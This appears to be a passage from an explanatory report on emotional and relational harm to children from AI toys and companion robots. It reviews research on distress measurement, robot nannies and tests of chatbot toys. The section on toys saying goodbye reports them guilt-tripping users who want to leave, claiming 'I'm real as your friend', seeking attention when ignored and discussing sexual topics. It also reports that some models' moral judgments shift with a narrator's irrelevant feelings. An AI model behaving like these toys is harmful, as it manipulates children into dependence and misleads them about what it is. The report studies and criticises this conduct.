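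More worryingly, a narrator's feelings can change a model's moral judgment even when they ought to be irrelevant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) took descriptions of moral situations and gave the narrator a positive or negative emotion, without changing what anyone did. Across seven models and two sets of situations, the smaller models changed their moral ratings more than the larger ones. The experiment didn't test how much weight models give to a victim's distress. But a cheap toy may well run on a small model, and its judgment about taking a child's bear away could depend on whether the parent describing it had a good day at work.

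## Can emotional harm to a child be measured?

To weigh a child's distress against something else, we need to know how large it is, and a program like JEREMY relies on the user's guess. Measuring distress is difficult, partly because there are three things to measure: how upset the child is when she loses the toy, how long the upset lasts, and whether it causes lasting impairment, such as anxiety that interferes with school. A child can score high on one and low on the others. The girl might cry just as hard over the dinosaur as over the rabbit, but only losing the rabbit would keep her awake for a fortnight, and even that needn't cause lasting impairment.

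### Distress, duration and lasting impairment

Distress in the first few minutes is the easiest to measure. An observer can time how long the girl cries and count how often she asks for the rabbit, and a second observer can check the result on video. Hospital staff score young children's pain in a similar way on the FLACC scale, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for face, legs, activity, cry and consolability, for a total out of 10. An observer can tell that one bout of crying was worse than another, but not whether the child is crying about a rabbit, a sore ear or a missed nap. Observation also misses children who go quiet when unhappy.

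The girl's parents know her and can often tell why she is crying, but their opinions about the toy may bias their judgment. A mother who has just thrown the rabbit away may want to believe that her daughter is only sulking. The girl's own account is the most direct evidence of how she feels, though a five-year-old who points to the saddest face on a chart might do the same over a broken biscuit. Physiological signals, such as heart rate or the stress hormone cortisol in saliva, don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they measure physical arousal, which can also come from excitement or exercise, as in a game of chase.

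Measuring how long the upset lasts usually falls to the parents, because observers can't follow a child home for a fortnight. The parents could keep a daily diary of when the girl fell asleep, how often she woke and whether she mentioned the rabbit. This is better than asking them a month later, when they will have forgotten much of it, or asking the girl, who may not know whether she was sad last Tuesday. A wristband that detects movement could check the record of her sleep, but it couldn't show why she was awake.

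Lasting impairment is the hardest to establish. Psychologists have standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, including the Screen for Child Anxiety Related Emotional Disorders (SCARED) and the Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale (RCADS). Both cover a child's symptoms in general, not the child's reaction to one event. A high score is a reason for a clinician to examine the child, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the girl's score rose in the months after she lost the rabbit, the cause might be the loss, a new school or a new baby brother. Observation and physiological signals have the same limitation. To attribute the change to the loss, researchers would need her score from before it and the scores of similar children who kept their toys.

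### Blankets and soft toys

*Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, a twin study, reports that research in Western countries has found attachments to objects in up to 60% of children. The rates are lower in cultures where young children spend much of the day and night close to their mothers. One hypothesis is that a blanket or soft toy helps a child cope with separation. If so, losing one may be worse for a child who sleeps alone than for one who shares her parents' bed.

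*Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* cites a study that found no significant behavioural differences between children with a transitional object and children without one. It adds that more than 30% of adolescents and young adults report using one. So the girl's attachment to her rabbit is no sign that anything is wrong with her, and it could last for many years.

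The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested how much children care about having one particular object. University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes how they showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy anything. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching object. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with every night. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

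Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* reports that young children accepted a perfect copy of a favourite toy more readily than a copy of something they were attached to. The comparison is important because children might simply distrust copies. The finding fits Wonderly's description of Blake, who rejects a blanket almost exactly like his own. But the experiment measured which object children preferred when they could choose either, so it doesn't show how upset they would have been with neither. Children can also prefer an original without having an emotional bond with it. In a second study, they often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy.

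Parents often try to replace a lost toy, but these results suggest that even an identical one may not satisfy a child who knows it is a copy. In a similar real case from Bristol, a girl called Laurel lost a toy called Mouse. A poster about the missing toy went up on the gates of a local park, but nobody found it, and a woman knitted a copy from a picture. Laurel was delighted, though she spotted the difference and never became as attached to the new one. Her delight suggests that even an imperfect replacement can relieve some of the distress.

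Researchers could test this more directly by taking children's blankets away for a week and recording how they sleep. Few parents would agree to this, and an ethics committee might not approve it.

### Robovie in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, watch an experimenter take away a humanoid robot that wasn't theirs. During a 15-minute session, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave it. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." An operator controlled Robovie throughout, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion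 that someone was doing so.

Straight afterwards, the first experimenter interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The table shows the percentage of children who made each of four judgments.

| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Robovie was right to call stopping its turn unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
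| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |

By comparison, 98% of the children said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, and none said so about a broom.

A child can judge that someone has wronged a robot without being harmed herself. She can think it unfair to interrupt Robovie's game and still go home cheerful. Conversely, a two-year-old can be distraught at losing a blanket without thinking that anyone has treated the blanket badly. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how many children were distressed.

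The study wasn't designed to find what share of the children were distressed. The table of contents of the *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (2010) lists codes for laughter, gaze, gestures and hugs, but none for a child's own distress. During the closet scene, 58% of the children looked at the experimenter they already knew, and only 3% gave more than a minimal spoken reply. The others may have been shocked, polite or unconcerned.

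The interviews are still relevant to the talking bear, because a girl who believes her bear is frightened in the cupboard has a reason to be upset besides missing it. Robovie's protest was scripted, and a toymaker could script a similar one, which would probably make losing the toy worse. We can't tell from the study how much worse, because its youngest children were nine and had known the robot for 15 minutes, while the girl is five and talks to her bear every day. We also can't safely assume that younger children would react more strongly, since the 9-year-olds' answers did not differ significantly from the 12-year-olds' on any of the study's overall scales.

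### The Moxie shutdown

The children who lost Moxie had lived with their robot. Embodied had given it the voice of a boy of about eight. Since 2020 it had held more than four million conversations and reached tens of thousands of American families. When the service closed, the company sent parents a letter meant to help them explain the shutdown to their children. The OpenMoxie project offered a way to keep the robot's basic functions running, but it required considerable programming skill.

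In August 2025, Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for videos of families saying goodbye. The 280 results included 11 different videos about the shutdown, and the researchers picked four that showed children in distress. The 72 American adults watched these as a four-minute film before saying who was responsible for the children's suffering.

The answers varied with the adults' politics. Democrats focused on the company's failures and favoured measures such as legislation, while Republicans put more weight on parents who had let their children become so dependent. The adults were almost evenly divided on whether such a service should have to continue, and many were unsure. Some who were parents suggested a managed phase-out and access to a counsellor. Other adults thought losing the robot was a useful lesson in coping with loss.

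The study measures adults' judgments, not harm to children, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't survey the affected families. The videos can't show how common such distress was, because there are only 11 of them, compared with tens of thousands of families. Parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them, and other parents may have comforted a sobbing child instead of filming. The clips are good evidence only that a few children were very upset when they heard the news.

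### When the robot leaves and when it stays

A randomised trial comes much closer to measuring lasting effects. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had been using Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin, for up to three months. Half the families, chosen at random, kept the robot, and the other half put it out of sight and out of reach for eight weeks. Guardians filled in SCARED and the children answered RCADS. The average scores are below, and higher scores mean more anxiety.

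| Measure and group | Start | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED (guardian), robot removed | 40.35 | 39.06 | 40.17 |
| SCARED (guardian), robot kept | 37.80 | 35.37 | 32.58 |
| RCADS (child), robot removed | 69.20 | 67.72 | 68.83 |
| RCADS (child), robot kept | 63.95 | 45.58 | 40.21 |

Whether losing the robot harmed the children depends on the baseline. The children who lost it were about as anxious at the end as at the start, so compared with how they were before, the loss did them no measurable harm. But the children who kept it became less anxious, and by the guardians' scores they improved by about 6.5 points more (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.5). Compared with how the children would have been with the robot, taking it away deprived them of some relief.

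The size of the effect is open to doubt. Guardians knew whether their child still had the robot, and those whose child kept it may have expected an improvement. The children's own scores differ even more, but a researcher had to read the questions aloud to every five- and six-year-old at the start, and Meng and colleagues treat these answers as exploratory. Answers within each questionnaire tended to agree with one another (internal consistency was 0.88 for SCARED and 0.86 for RCADS, where 1 is the maximum), but this could also happen if a hopeful parent exaggerated all of them.

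The trial provides less evidence about grief. Its first follow-up came after four weeks, when a miserable first week might no longer have affected the scores. The only evidence about that week is what guardians remembered in interviews. They often described a brief adjustment followed by stability, and one said that the child asked a few times where the robot was but "adapted after about a week." Other pleasures may also have eased the loss. Eleven guardians in this group mentioned more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine mentioned more television or tablet time.

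The researchers had also warned guardians to expect some disappointment, advised them on how to respond, and asked them to watch for signs such as prolonged loss of sleep. Families could have the robot back at the end, whereas Moxie's owners got a letter but no promise that the robot would return.

*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same trial, since the two papers share several scores and interview quotations. It too reports that parents noticed only "short-lived disappointment" when the robot left. However, it counts 21 children who finished the trial without the robot, while the other paper lists only 20 assigned to that group, and some of the scores also differ. The papers agree on the direction of the main results, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

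Families who are free to keep a robot may do so long after the child has outgrown it. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to 19 families that had bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud to preschoolers, and had taken part in a study in 2021. Four years later, 18 of them still had it, and the other had given it to a cousin's child. One mother recalled that when the battery ran out, her nine-year-old son cried "He's dead! We killed him!", then sighed with relief almost as soon as they plugged the robot in and it restarted. Stories like this show that children can become very attached to a robot, but Zhao and McEwen relied on interviews and had no scale for comparing the boy's distress with another child's.

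A robot that researchers lend to a family eventually has to leave. Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, placed one with ten families for a week to help them talk about school. One child told it, "you're my new best friend." One father, the only parent to raise the issue, worried about what would happen if a robot stayed for a year, and he wanted to know what breaking the relationship could do to a child before anyone tried it. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should plan a robot's departure as well as its arrival, including how to prepare the family and explain why the robot is leaving. A simple way to start answering the father's question would be to ask the children how they feel a week after the robot leaves, and again after a month.

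### Can a machine tell that a child is upset?

A bear with a camera could try to do the measuring itself. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five openly available programs that classify facial expressions and had learned almost entirely from adult faces. The error rates on children depended on how natural the pictures were:

- On posed studio photographs, the programs were wrong 4% to 34% of the time.
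- On more varied photographs of children aged two to eight, they were wrong 36% to 51% of the time.
- On videos of spontaneous reactions, they were wrong 58% to 70% of the time. Always answering "happy" would have been wrong 66% of the time.

In another set of videos, the programs detected only happiness appreciably better than chance. They also misidentified the emotion in 32% to 56% of a standard set of photographs of adults.

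Some of the mistakes would be a problem for a toy that is supposed to notice distress. In the varied photographs, the programs labelled 56% of fearful faces as surprised and only 38% as fearful. They were right about 69% of faces with closed mouths but only 46% of faces with open mouths, which a wailing child would have, and they tended to mistake a dropped jaw for surprise. The programs were also less accurate for South Asian children (53%) than for white (61%) or Black children (60%), though the sample included only ten South Asian children.

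Hallmen and colleagues raised accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points on the two largest collections by retraining only the last stage of each program on pictures from the collection it was about to classify. The gain did not carry over to other collections of children's faces. A bear might do better by learning one child's face over several months, but it would have to record her constantly.

Other technology may be more accurate. The audit didn't include large general-purpose AI models, and a bear could use its microphone, since a loud wail is probably easier to detect than a frown. But recognising an expression still wouldn't be the same as measuring a feeling, because a child who poses as sad for a photographer may not be sad, and a girl who misses her rabbit may look calm at breakfast.

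### An estimate for a missing toy

Suppose the household robot has to estimate, before it throws out the rabbit, how much this would harm the girl. It would need to know:

- whether she is attached to this particular rabbit or would accept another
- how well she was sleeping and coping before the loss
- how upset similar children were after losing similar toys, preferably from daily records
- how those children compared, months later, with children who kept their toys
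- how much longer she would have cared about the rabbit anyway

If a child would have abandoned a toy within a month, taking it away deprives her of much less than a year of play. Families in the Luka study kept the robot but used it much less after the first year. In *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022) placed a reading robot with 14 families for four weeks and found that use depended on holidays, visitors, parents' involvement and the children's own interests.

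Without such information, the estimate would be very rough. Suppose the robot guesses that the girl would be upset for ten minutes to an hour a day, and that this would last between two days and four weeks. These ranges are invented, but neither seems unreasonable for a five-year-old who has lost a favourite toy. The total could then be anywhere from 20 minutes to 28 hours, an 84-fold difference. Uncertainty about how intense the distress would be widens the range further.

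The risk of lasting impairment is harder to estimate because it is probably small. Suppose none of the 18 children who gave up Qrobot and completed the final measurements had lasting distress, as the guardians' accounts suggest. If the true rate were 15%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no cases among 18 children, so the trial can't rule out a rate of about that size. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need to find no cases among about 300 children.

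Detecting small changes in average anxiety would also take a larger trial. At the start, the guardians' SCARED scores had a standard deviation of roughly 9 points. With that spread, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 140 children in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Even a precise answer about autistic children and a fairly new robot might not apply to a girl who has slept with the same toy rabbit since she was a baby.

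A wide margin of error doesn't matter much when one of the options is easy and carries little risk. The robot can ask her parents before it throws the rabbit away, which takes ten seconds and is worth doing even if the loss would cause only 20 minutes of crying. Keeping the talking bear and taking it away could both do harm, so a better estimate would be worth some effort. Her parents could try a weekend without the bear and keep a diary of how she sleeps. They would learn more about their own daughter that way than from any of these studies, though a weekend is too short to show whether she would still miss the bear after a month.

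## Can a companion robot damage a child's relationships with people?

A diary of the girl's sleep might show how much she misses the bear, but not whether the bear had been weakening her relationship with her parents. Weakening that relationship would be relational harm, and she might not feel it. She could be happy telling the bear about her day and gradually stop telling her mother.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, made a detailed case for worrying about this when companies in Japan and South Korea were starting to sell robots that watched over small children. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, argue roughly as follows:

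- Robots that keep children safe and amused will let parents leave them for much longer than television does.
- Children will form what they take to be real relationships with these robots.
- A robot can't understand and meet a small child's needs as a sensitive carer does.
- A child who depends on an insensitive carer may form an insecure attachment or even develop an attachment disorder.

They conclude that it would be wrong to use a robot as a substitute nanny or a child's main carer. They don't object to robots as toys, so their argument applies to the bear only if it takes over part of a parent's job.

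### The case against robot nannies

Television keeps a child quiet for a while, but then she gets restless and somebody has to check on her. A robot that could follow her around, warn her away from the cooker and call for help would let adults leave her alone for much longer. The Sharkeys quote customer reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot, including one from a mother who said it kept her 18-month-old busy "for hours on end." They couldn't authenticate the reviews, and some read like satire, so the claim that robots would lead to longer absences was mostly a prediction.

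They had better evidence that children bond with robots. In one study, a small humanoid robot spent five months in a day care centre with toddlers aged 10 to 24 months, who hugged it, looked after it and touched it more than they touched a teddy bear. In another, 60 children aged 5 to 13 met two robots at MIT. When a robot failed to speak, children said it was deaf, shy or asleep. They still saw the robots as possible friends after the researchers showed them the machinery.

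The argument depends most on the claim about sensitivity. A robot can giggle whenever a child pats its head, but a good carer also works out what the child needs. The Sharkeys point out that a child who is crying over a lost toy needs a different response from one who is crying because someone has abused her. A program that recognises only a sad face can't distinguish between them. Today's chatbot toys can ask what is wrong, but they don't always interpret the answer correctly.

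In developmental psychology, attachment is the deep emotional bond between a baby and her main carer. This is narrower than Wonderly's sense, in which a child can be attached to a blanket. A securely attached child takes comfort from her carer and feels safe enough to explore. If the carer keeps misreading her, for example by playing with her when she is tired, she may form an avoidant attachment. Unpredictable care can make her clingy, and a frightening carer can leave her with no consistent way of seeking comfort.

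These insecure patterns are not illnesses, but reactive attachment disorder is a clinical diagnosis. A child with the disorder either fails to respond normally to other people or is indiscriminately friendly. The Sharkeys argue that a child left with a robot would at best become insecurely attached and would more likely develop a disorder. Later in the paper, however, they say that nobody can tell without systematic experiments whether even exclusive care by a robot would cause an illness.

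### From orphanages to an hour with a bear

The most alarming research cited on this question concerns severe neglect. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned children in institutions to move to foster families or stay, and those who stayed scored much lower on tests of intellectual ability. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the institutions harmed them. But the children there lacked nearly everything a family provides, so the study can't show what happens to a child who has both attentive parents and a robot.

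In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with dummy mothers. The monkeys clung to a dummy covered in soft cloth and explored more bravely when it was there, but they still grew up rocking, clutching themselves and reacting oddly to other monkeys. An object can therefore comfort an infant without teaching it how to live with others, and the Sharkeys fear the same of robots. The comparison with the girl is weak, though, because Harlow's monkeys had no mothers to go back to.

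Research on ordinary childcare is more relevant. One study measured the stress hormone cortisol in children aged three to five. Levels were similar in children at home with their mothers and children whose childminders were focused and responsive, but higher in groups where children got less attention. In another study, teachers reported more problems in children who had spent more time in childcare centres. The Sharkeys infer that a child regularly looked after by a robot for part of the day might become somewhat stressed and a little harder to manage. This is reasonable if the robot replaces an attentive adult, but much less convincing if it plays with the girl while her father cooks in the same room, since she can still go to him.

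The Sharkeys concede that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television, if people are careful about what the robot may do. They also admit they don't know whether the harm from exclusive care decreases gradually with less use, so that short daily use would still do some harm. Some toys now on sale come with 30 hours of free use a month, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. That is about an hour a day, well under the couple of hours the Sharkeys consider.

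The effect of the bear on the girl's relationships probably depends more on what their time together replaces than on how long it lasts. Replacing cartoons does little harm, but if her father stops reading to her for half an hour at bedtime because the bear tells stories, she loses about 180 hours a year with him.

### Bryson's reply

In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson shares several of the Sharkeys' concerns but thinks they exaggerate the danger. She argues that robot nannies are in most respects no more dangerous than other artefacts and childcare practices that people already accept. Parents leave children with televisions, dogs and other children, and have a fair idea of the risks. They would learn about robots in the same way, from magazines, chat shows and the occasional horror story. She expects robots to add to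 human care more often than they replace it, because a responsible person would still have to stay close enough to handle an emergency.

Bryson also relies on the law. No company wants to be liable for damaging children, so she predicted that companies would sell these robots only as toys or monitoring devices and would play down the robots' abilities. She thought parents who trusted a robot too much would mostly be deceiving themselves.

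She was right that companies sell the products as toys. Common Sense Media found some labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertisements feature children of three to eight, which looks like an attempt to avoid liability. But companies haven't played down the friendship. The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes the robot maker Miko's slogan, "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship."

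Parents seem closer to her prediction. In a Common Sense poll, 56% explicitly didn't want an AI toy to be a companion for their child, and 23% said they were likely to use one instead of screen time, which would replace time on a tablet rather than time with a parent. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the poll covered 1,004 parents of children up to the age of eight, and that 49% had bought such a toy or were considering it. What parents do may differ from what they tell a pollster.

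Bryson adds a risk that she says the Sharkeys missed. Robots interact more predictably than people, and some children may prefer that. They might then bond less closely with their parents and friends, and could end up with a lifelong preference for machines. She suggests looking for early evidence among people who would rather play online games against a computer than another person. But if those people turned out to be more introverted, that wouldn't show that the computer was bad for them. A shy girl might choose the machine because she is shy, and gain some confidence from it.

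Current AI toys are a poor test of this idea because they are erratic. The main things a child can depend on are that they are always available and almost always agreeable. If Bryson is right, making them work better could increase the risk.

### Is it harmful to believe that a toy loves you?

Suppose the girl believes that her bear loves her. This makes her happy, and she still has her friends and runs to her mother when she falls over. Has the toymaker harmed her by encouraging the belief?

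On a hedonist view, the girl's false belief that her bear loves her clearly doesn't harm her in itself. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists deception as a fundamental harm, along with poorer relationships with other people. It counts someone as harmed if she is worse off overall than she would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The girl is better off than she would be without a bear. Compared with a girl whose equally entertaining bear admits that it can't love her, she lacks only a true belief. By this definition, then, she is harmed only if a false belief is bad for her in itself, and the paper takes no stance on which of its listed harms are bad in themselves.

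The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom the Sharkeys quote, objected to robot pets for vulnerable old people. He argued that owners can benefit much from such a pet only if they keep deluding themselves about what it is, which violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. A five-year-old probably doesn't have this duty, since young children often play pretend. But Sparrow also thinks it unethical to design robots that encourage the delusion, so a toymaker could be doing wrong even if the child is no worse off.

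The Sharkeys judge an illusion by its use and consequences. They see nothing wrong with a puppet show, even if very young children think the puppets have minds. They object when an illusion draws a child into a false relationship, or leads her parents to overestimate what a robot can do for her.

With an ordinary toy, the child controls the pretence. She decides that her rabbit is lonely, and can decide that it has cheered up when dinner is ready. A talking bear can keep talking after she stops pretending, so she may find it harder to treat their play as a game. In one study that the Sharkeys cite, preschoolers described a robotic dog and a stuffed dog in much the same way, and about two-thirds said the robot had mental states. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times. They may have thought the robot would mind, or been a little afraid of it.

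The example assumes that the belief has no other effects, which is doubtful because children act on what they believe. If the girl thinks the bear will be sad without her, she has a reason to stay in her room when her cousin wants to play. If she thinks it understands her, she may tell it about a bad day and feel no need to tell anyone else. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), by the American campaign group Fairplay, warns that young children may learn to trust AI as they trust their caregivers. This is a prediction, but it describes how a pleasant belief could become harmful. Believing that a toy loves her probably doesn't harm a five-year-old by itself, any more than believing in the Easter Bunny does. It harms her if she relies on the toy for something it can't provide, such as help when another child is bullying her.

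### What toys said to adults who wanted to leave

A year before its tests of seven toys, the US PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The team bought four chatbot toys and could fully test three: a stuffed rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma and a small robot with a screen called Miko 3. No children took part. Adult researchers talked to the toys and, among other things, said they had to leave.

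Miko 3 did the most to keep the conversation going. It once replied, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you," and when a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher said "I want to play with my friends," it played a nursery rhyme with a music video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the maker intended this to regain a child's attention. It may have been an error, since Common Sense testers also saw Miko 3 mistake an unrelated remark for a song request.

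Grok sometimes said goodbye cheerfully and sometimes said "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead. Kumma said it would be there whenever the researcher wanted to talk. But Kumma also discussed sexual topics in explicit detail, so a toy that politely lets a child leave may still be unsuitable in other ways.

The replies varied between conversations, and Murray and colleagues present them as a sample without saying how often each kind occurred. They show that a child could hear such things, but not that any child has stayed in her room because of such a reply. In a later analysis, reported by The National (2025), PIRG argued that toymakers should not design or market AI toys as emotional companions for children. The replies support that recommendation, because a toy can say goodbye without claiming to be sad.

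Common Sense Media's tests have the same limitation. Its researchers used accounts that gave ages from 6 to 13 to talk to Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to regain the tester's attention. When a tester worried about using Bondu too much, it answered, "I'm real as your friend."

Common Sense rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children. In its poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and Common Sense concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of outputs and the other is a share of parents, and some testers deliberately raised subjects such as self-harm. Parents may well be missing inappropriate remarks, since 33% of those whose children used the toys weren't sure whether anything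 inappropriate had come up.

Common Sense also claims that its testing confirmed parents' fears that AI toys would reduce traditional play, but it can't have, because no child in the tests gave up any play. It lists distress at being separated from the toy as a warning sign of an unhealthy relationship, but many children feel the same distress when separated from a blanket.

### What happened when children played with them

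The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres as they played with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company that makes Grok and Grem. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were three to five years old, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*.

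Gabbo responded poorly at moments when children most need a sensitive carer. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad," it misheard, told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. When a five-year-old said "I love you," it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, but it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

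The researchers suggest that the first reply may have signalled to the child that being sad was unimportant, though the child may have taken it differently. They saw several children become frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening. Children also hugged it, kissed it and said they loved it, though Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said this might only reflect their vivid imaginations. She worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of a grown-up, and then get comfort from neither.

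That is the relational harm that the girl's parents should fear most, but the filmed play sessions can't show whether it happens at home. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes the project as the first systematic study of how these toys influence development in children under five. One of the study's authors co-directs CHIA, a research centre. The study is good evidence of how the toy and the children behaved together, but the researchers would have had to follow the children for much longer and compare them with other children to show an influence on development.

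*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes what children did when they wanted a toy to stop. In two sessions in October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 played in small groups with the toys Grok, Grem and Gabbo, which switched off only at the phrase "go to sleep." A boy called Elias tried "Go to bed" and several other versions, and later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." He and his partner also told the toy it was under arrest. Three girls who disliked another toy's song shouted at the toy, shook it and banged it.

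These children were annoyed that they couldn't get away, and none of them seemed to feel guilty about wanting to. This is rather reassuring about emotional manipulation, though less so about whether the toys do what children ask. But the children were older than the girl, had known the toys for less than an hour and were with adult researchers they already trusted. One of the children, Ivy, was disappointed that her toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. Two boys also showed a hint of the preference that Bryson predicted when they said that Alexa interrupted less and responded faster than their toy.

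In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of 76 children aged seven to nine, from five elementary schools. In a two-week workshop, each child designed a chatbot version of a familiar toy and then talked to it on a computer. Most of the children gave their toys kind personalities, supportive roles and rules about how to treat people. When a toy didn't behave as they expected, they usually corrected it and tried again. These choices suggest what children want from a toy friend, but the study didn't measure how such a friend affects their other friendships.

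*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study in which playful use of companion chatbots could develop into strong attachment and overuse for some teens, but it warns that these findings don't apply directly to younger children. A five-year-old whose mother can hear what the bear says is in a very different position from a teenager alone with a phone at night.

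### The claimed benefits

Supporters of these toys think the toys could improve children's relationships. A Miko executive told The Republic that the company's robot encourages children to interact more with friends and family, but offered no data. The Cambridge researchers found that AI toys did badly at pretend play and at play involving several people, both of which are important for learning to get on with others. A toy that agrees with everything also gives a child little practice at compromise.

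Dangol and colleagues saw children cooperate, taking turns with the toys and working out together why one wouldn't respond. When Logan said they knew three things about their toy, Ivy corrected him, saying they also knew it had never heard of Taylor Swift. So an AI toy can give children something to do together, as a ball can. But the researchers had put these children in groups, and a child playing alone with the toy would have nobody to cooperate with.

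The claim about language is more plausible, and most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study believed that AI toys could help children learn to communicate. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a consultation with people who work in early-years education, reports similar hopes, along with fears about privacy and safeguarding. These are opinions about what might happen, but Murray and colleagues mention one study in which a chatbot improved children's results in elementary school English classes for speakers of other languages. That is evidence of learning, but learning more words doesn't necessarily improve a child's relationships with other people.

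Comfort is another likely benefit, and Bryson thought that the Sharkeys had neglected it. In studies of the robotic dog AIBO, both preschoolers and older children said they would like its company if they were sad. Soft toys also comfort children, without the risk of mishearing them. The effect on the girl's relationships depends on whether talking to the bear calms her down enough to tell her mother what happened or makes telling her mother seem unnecessary. None of the studies of AI toys followed children home to find out which happens.

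For autistic children there is at least the randomised Qrobot trial, in which anxiety fell among those who kept the robot. This is useful, but a calmer child doesn't necessarily have closer friendships, and the families who mentioned doing more together were some of those without the robot. The Sharkeys didn't object to therapeutic robots, but a benefit to autistic children wouldn't show that the girl needs a talking bear.

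The most convincing benefits come from robots that connect a child with a person. The Sharkeys describe two soft robots, Huggable and Probo, that were being developed so that a parent could talk to and hug a child from far away, for example when the child is in hospital. The robot that Xu and colleagues lent to families was similarly meant to get parents and children talking about school. When such a robot works, the child gets more of her parents' company, so the Sharkeys' main objection doesn't apply.

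### The missing long-term studies

In November 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that it was too early for long-term studies of how AI chatbots affect children. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues still described research on children's actual interactions with generative AI toys as limited. Nobody appears to have published a study that:

- follows young children who own such toys for a year or more and measures their attachment to their parents or the quality of their friendships
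- randomly gives some families an AI toy and others an ordinary soft toy, then compares the children's relationships
- compares children who use an AI toy for different lengths of time each day, to see whether there is a safe amount
- records whether children who confide in a toy tell their parents less

The studies of Qrobot and Luka come closest, but the Qrobot study was short and mainly measured anxiety, and the Luka study relied on interviews. The Sharkeys point out that it would be unethical to leave children in a robot's care for long periods as an experiment. Researchers could avoid that problem by studying families who have already bought a toy, but those families may differ from others in ways that also affect their children. Parents who are short of time might be more likely to buy a talking bear, and their children might confide in them less even without one.

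## Which emotional harms do standards and laws recognise?

The people who write standards and laws have had to decide which emotional harms count before any long-term studies of AI toys were available. Some rules cover almost any upset, while others cover only damage a doctor would recognise. Two American states have banned the toys without waiting for proof that they harmed any child.

### A British standard with no minimum

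The widest definition comes from BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. They quote three definitions from the 2016 edition:

- An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being."
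- An ethical hazard is "a potential source of ethical harm."
- An ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, given "the frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard."

Designers use these definitions in ethical risk assessment, which extends ordinary safety assessment to psychological, social and environmental harms.

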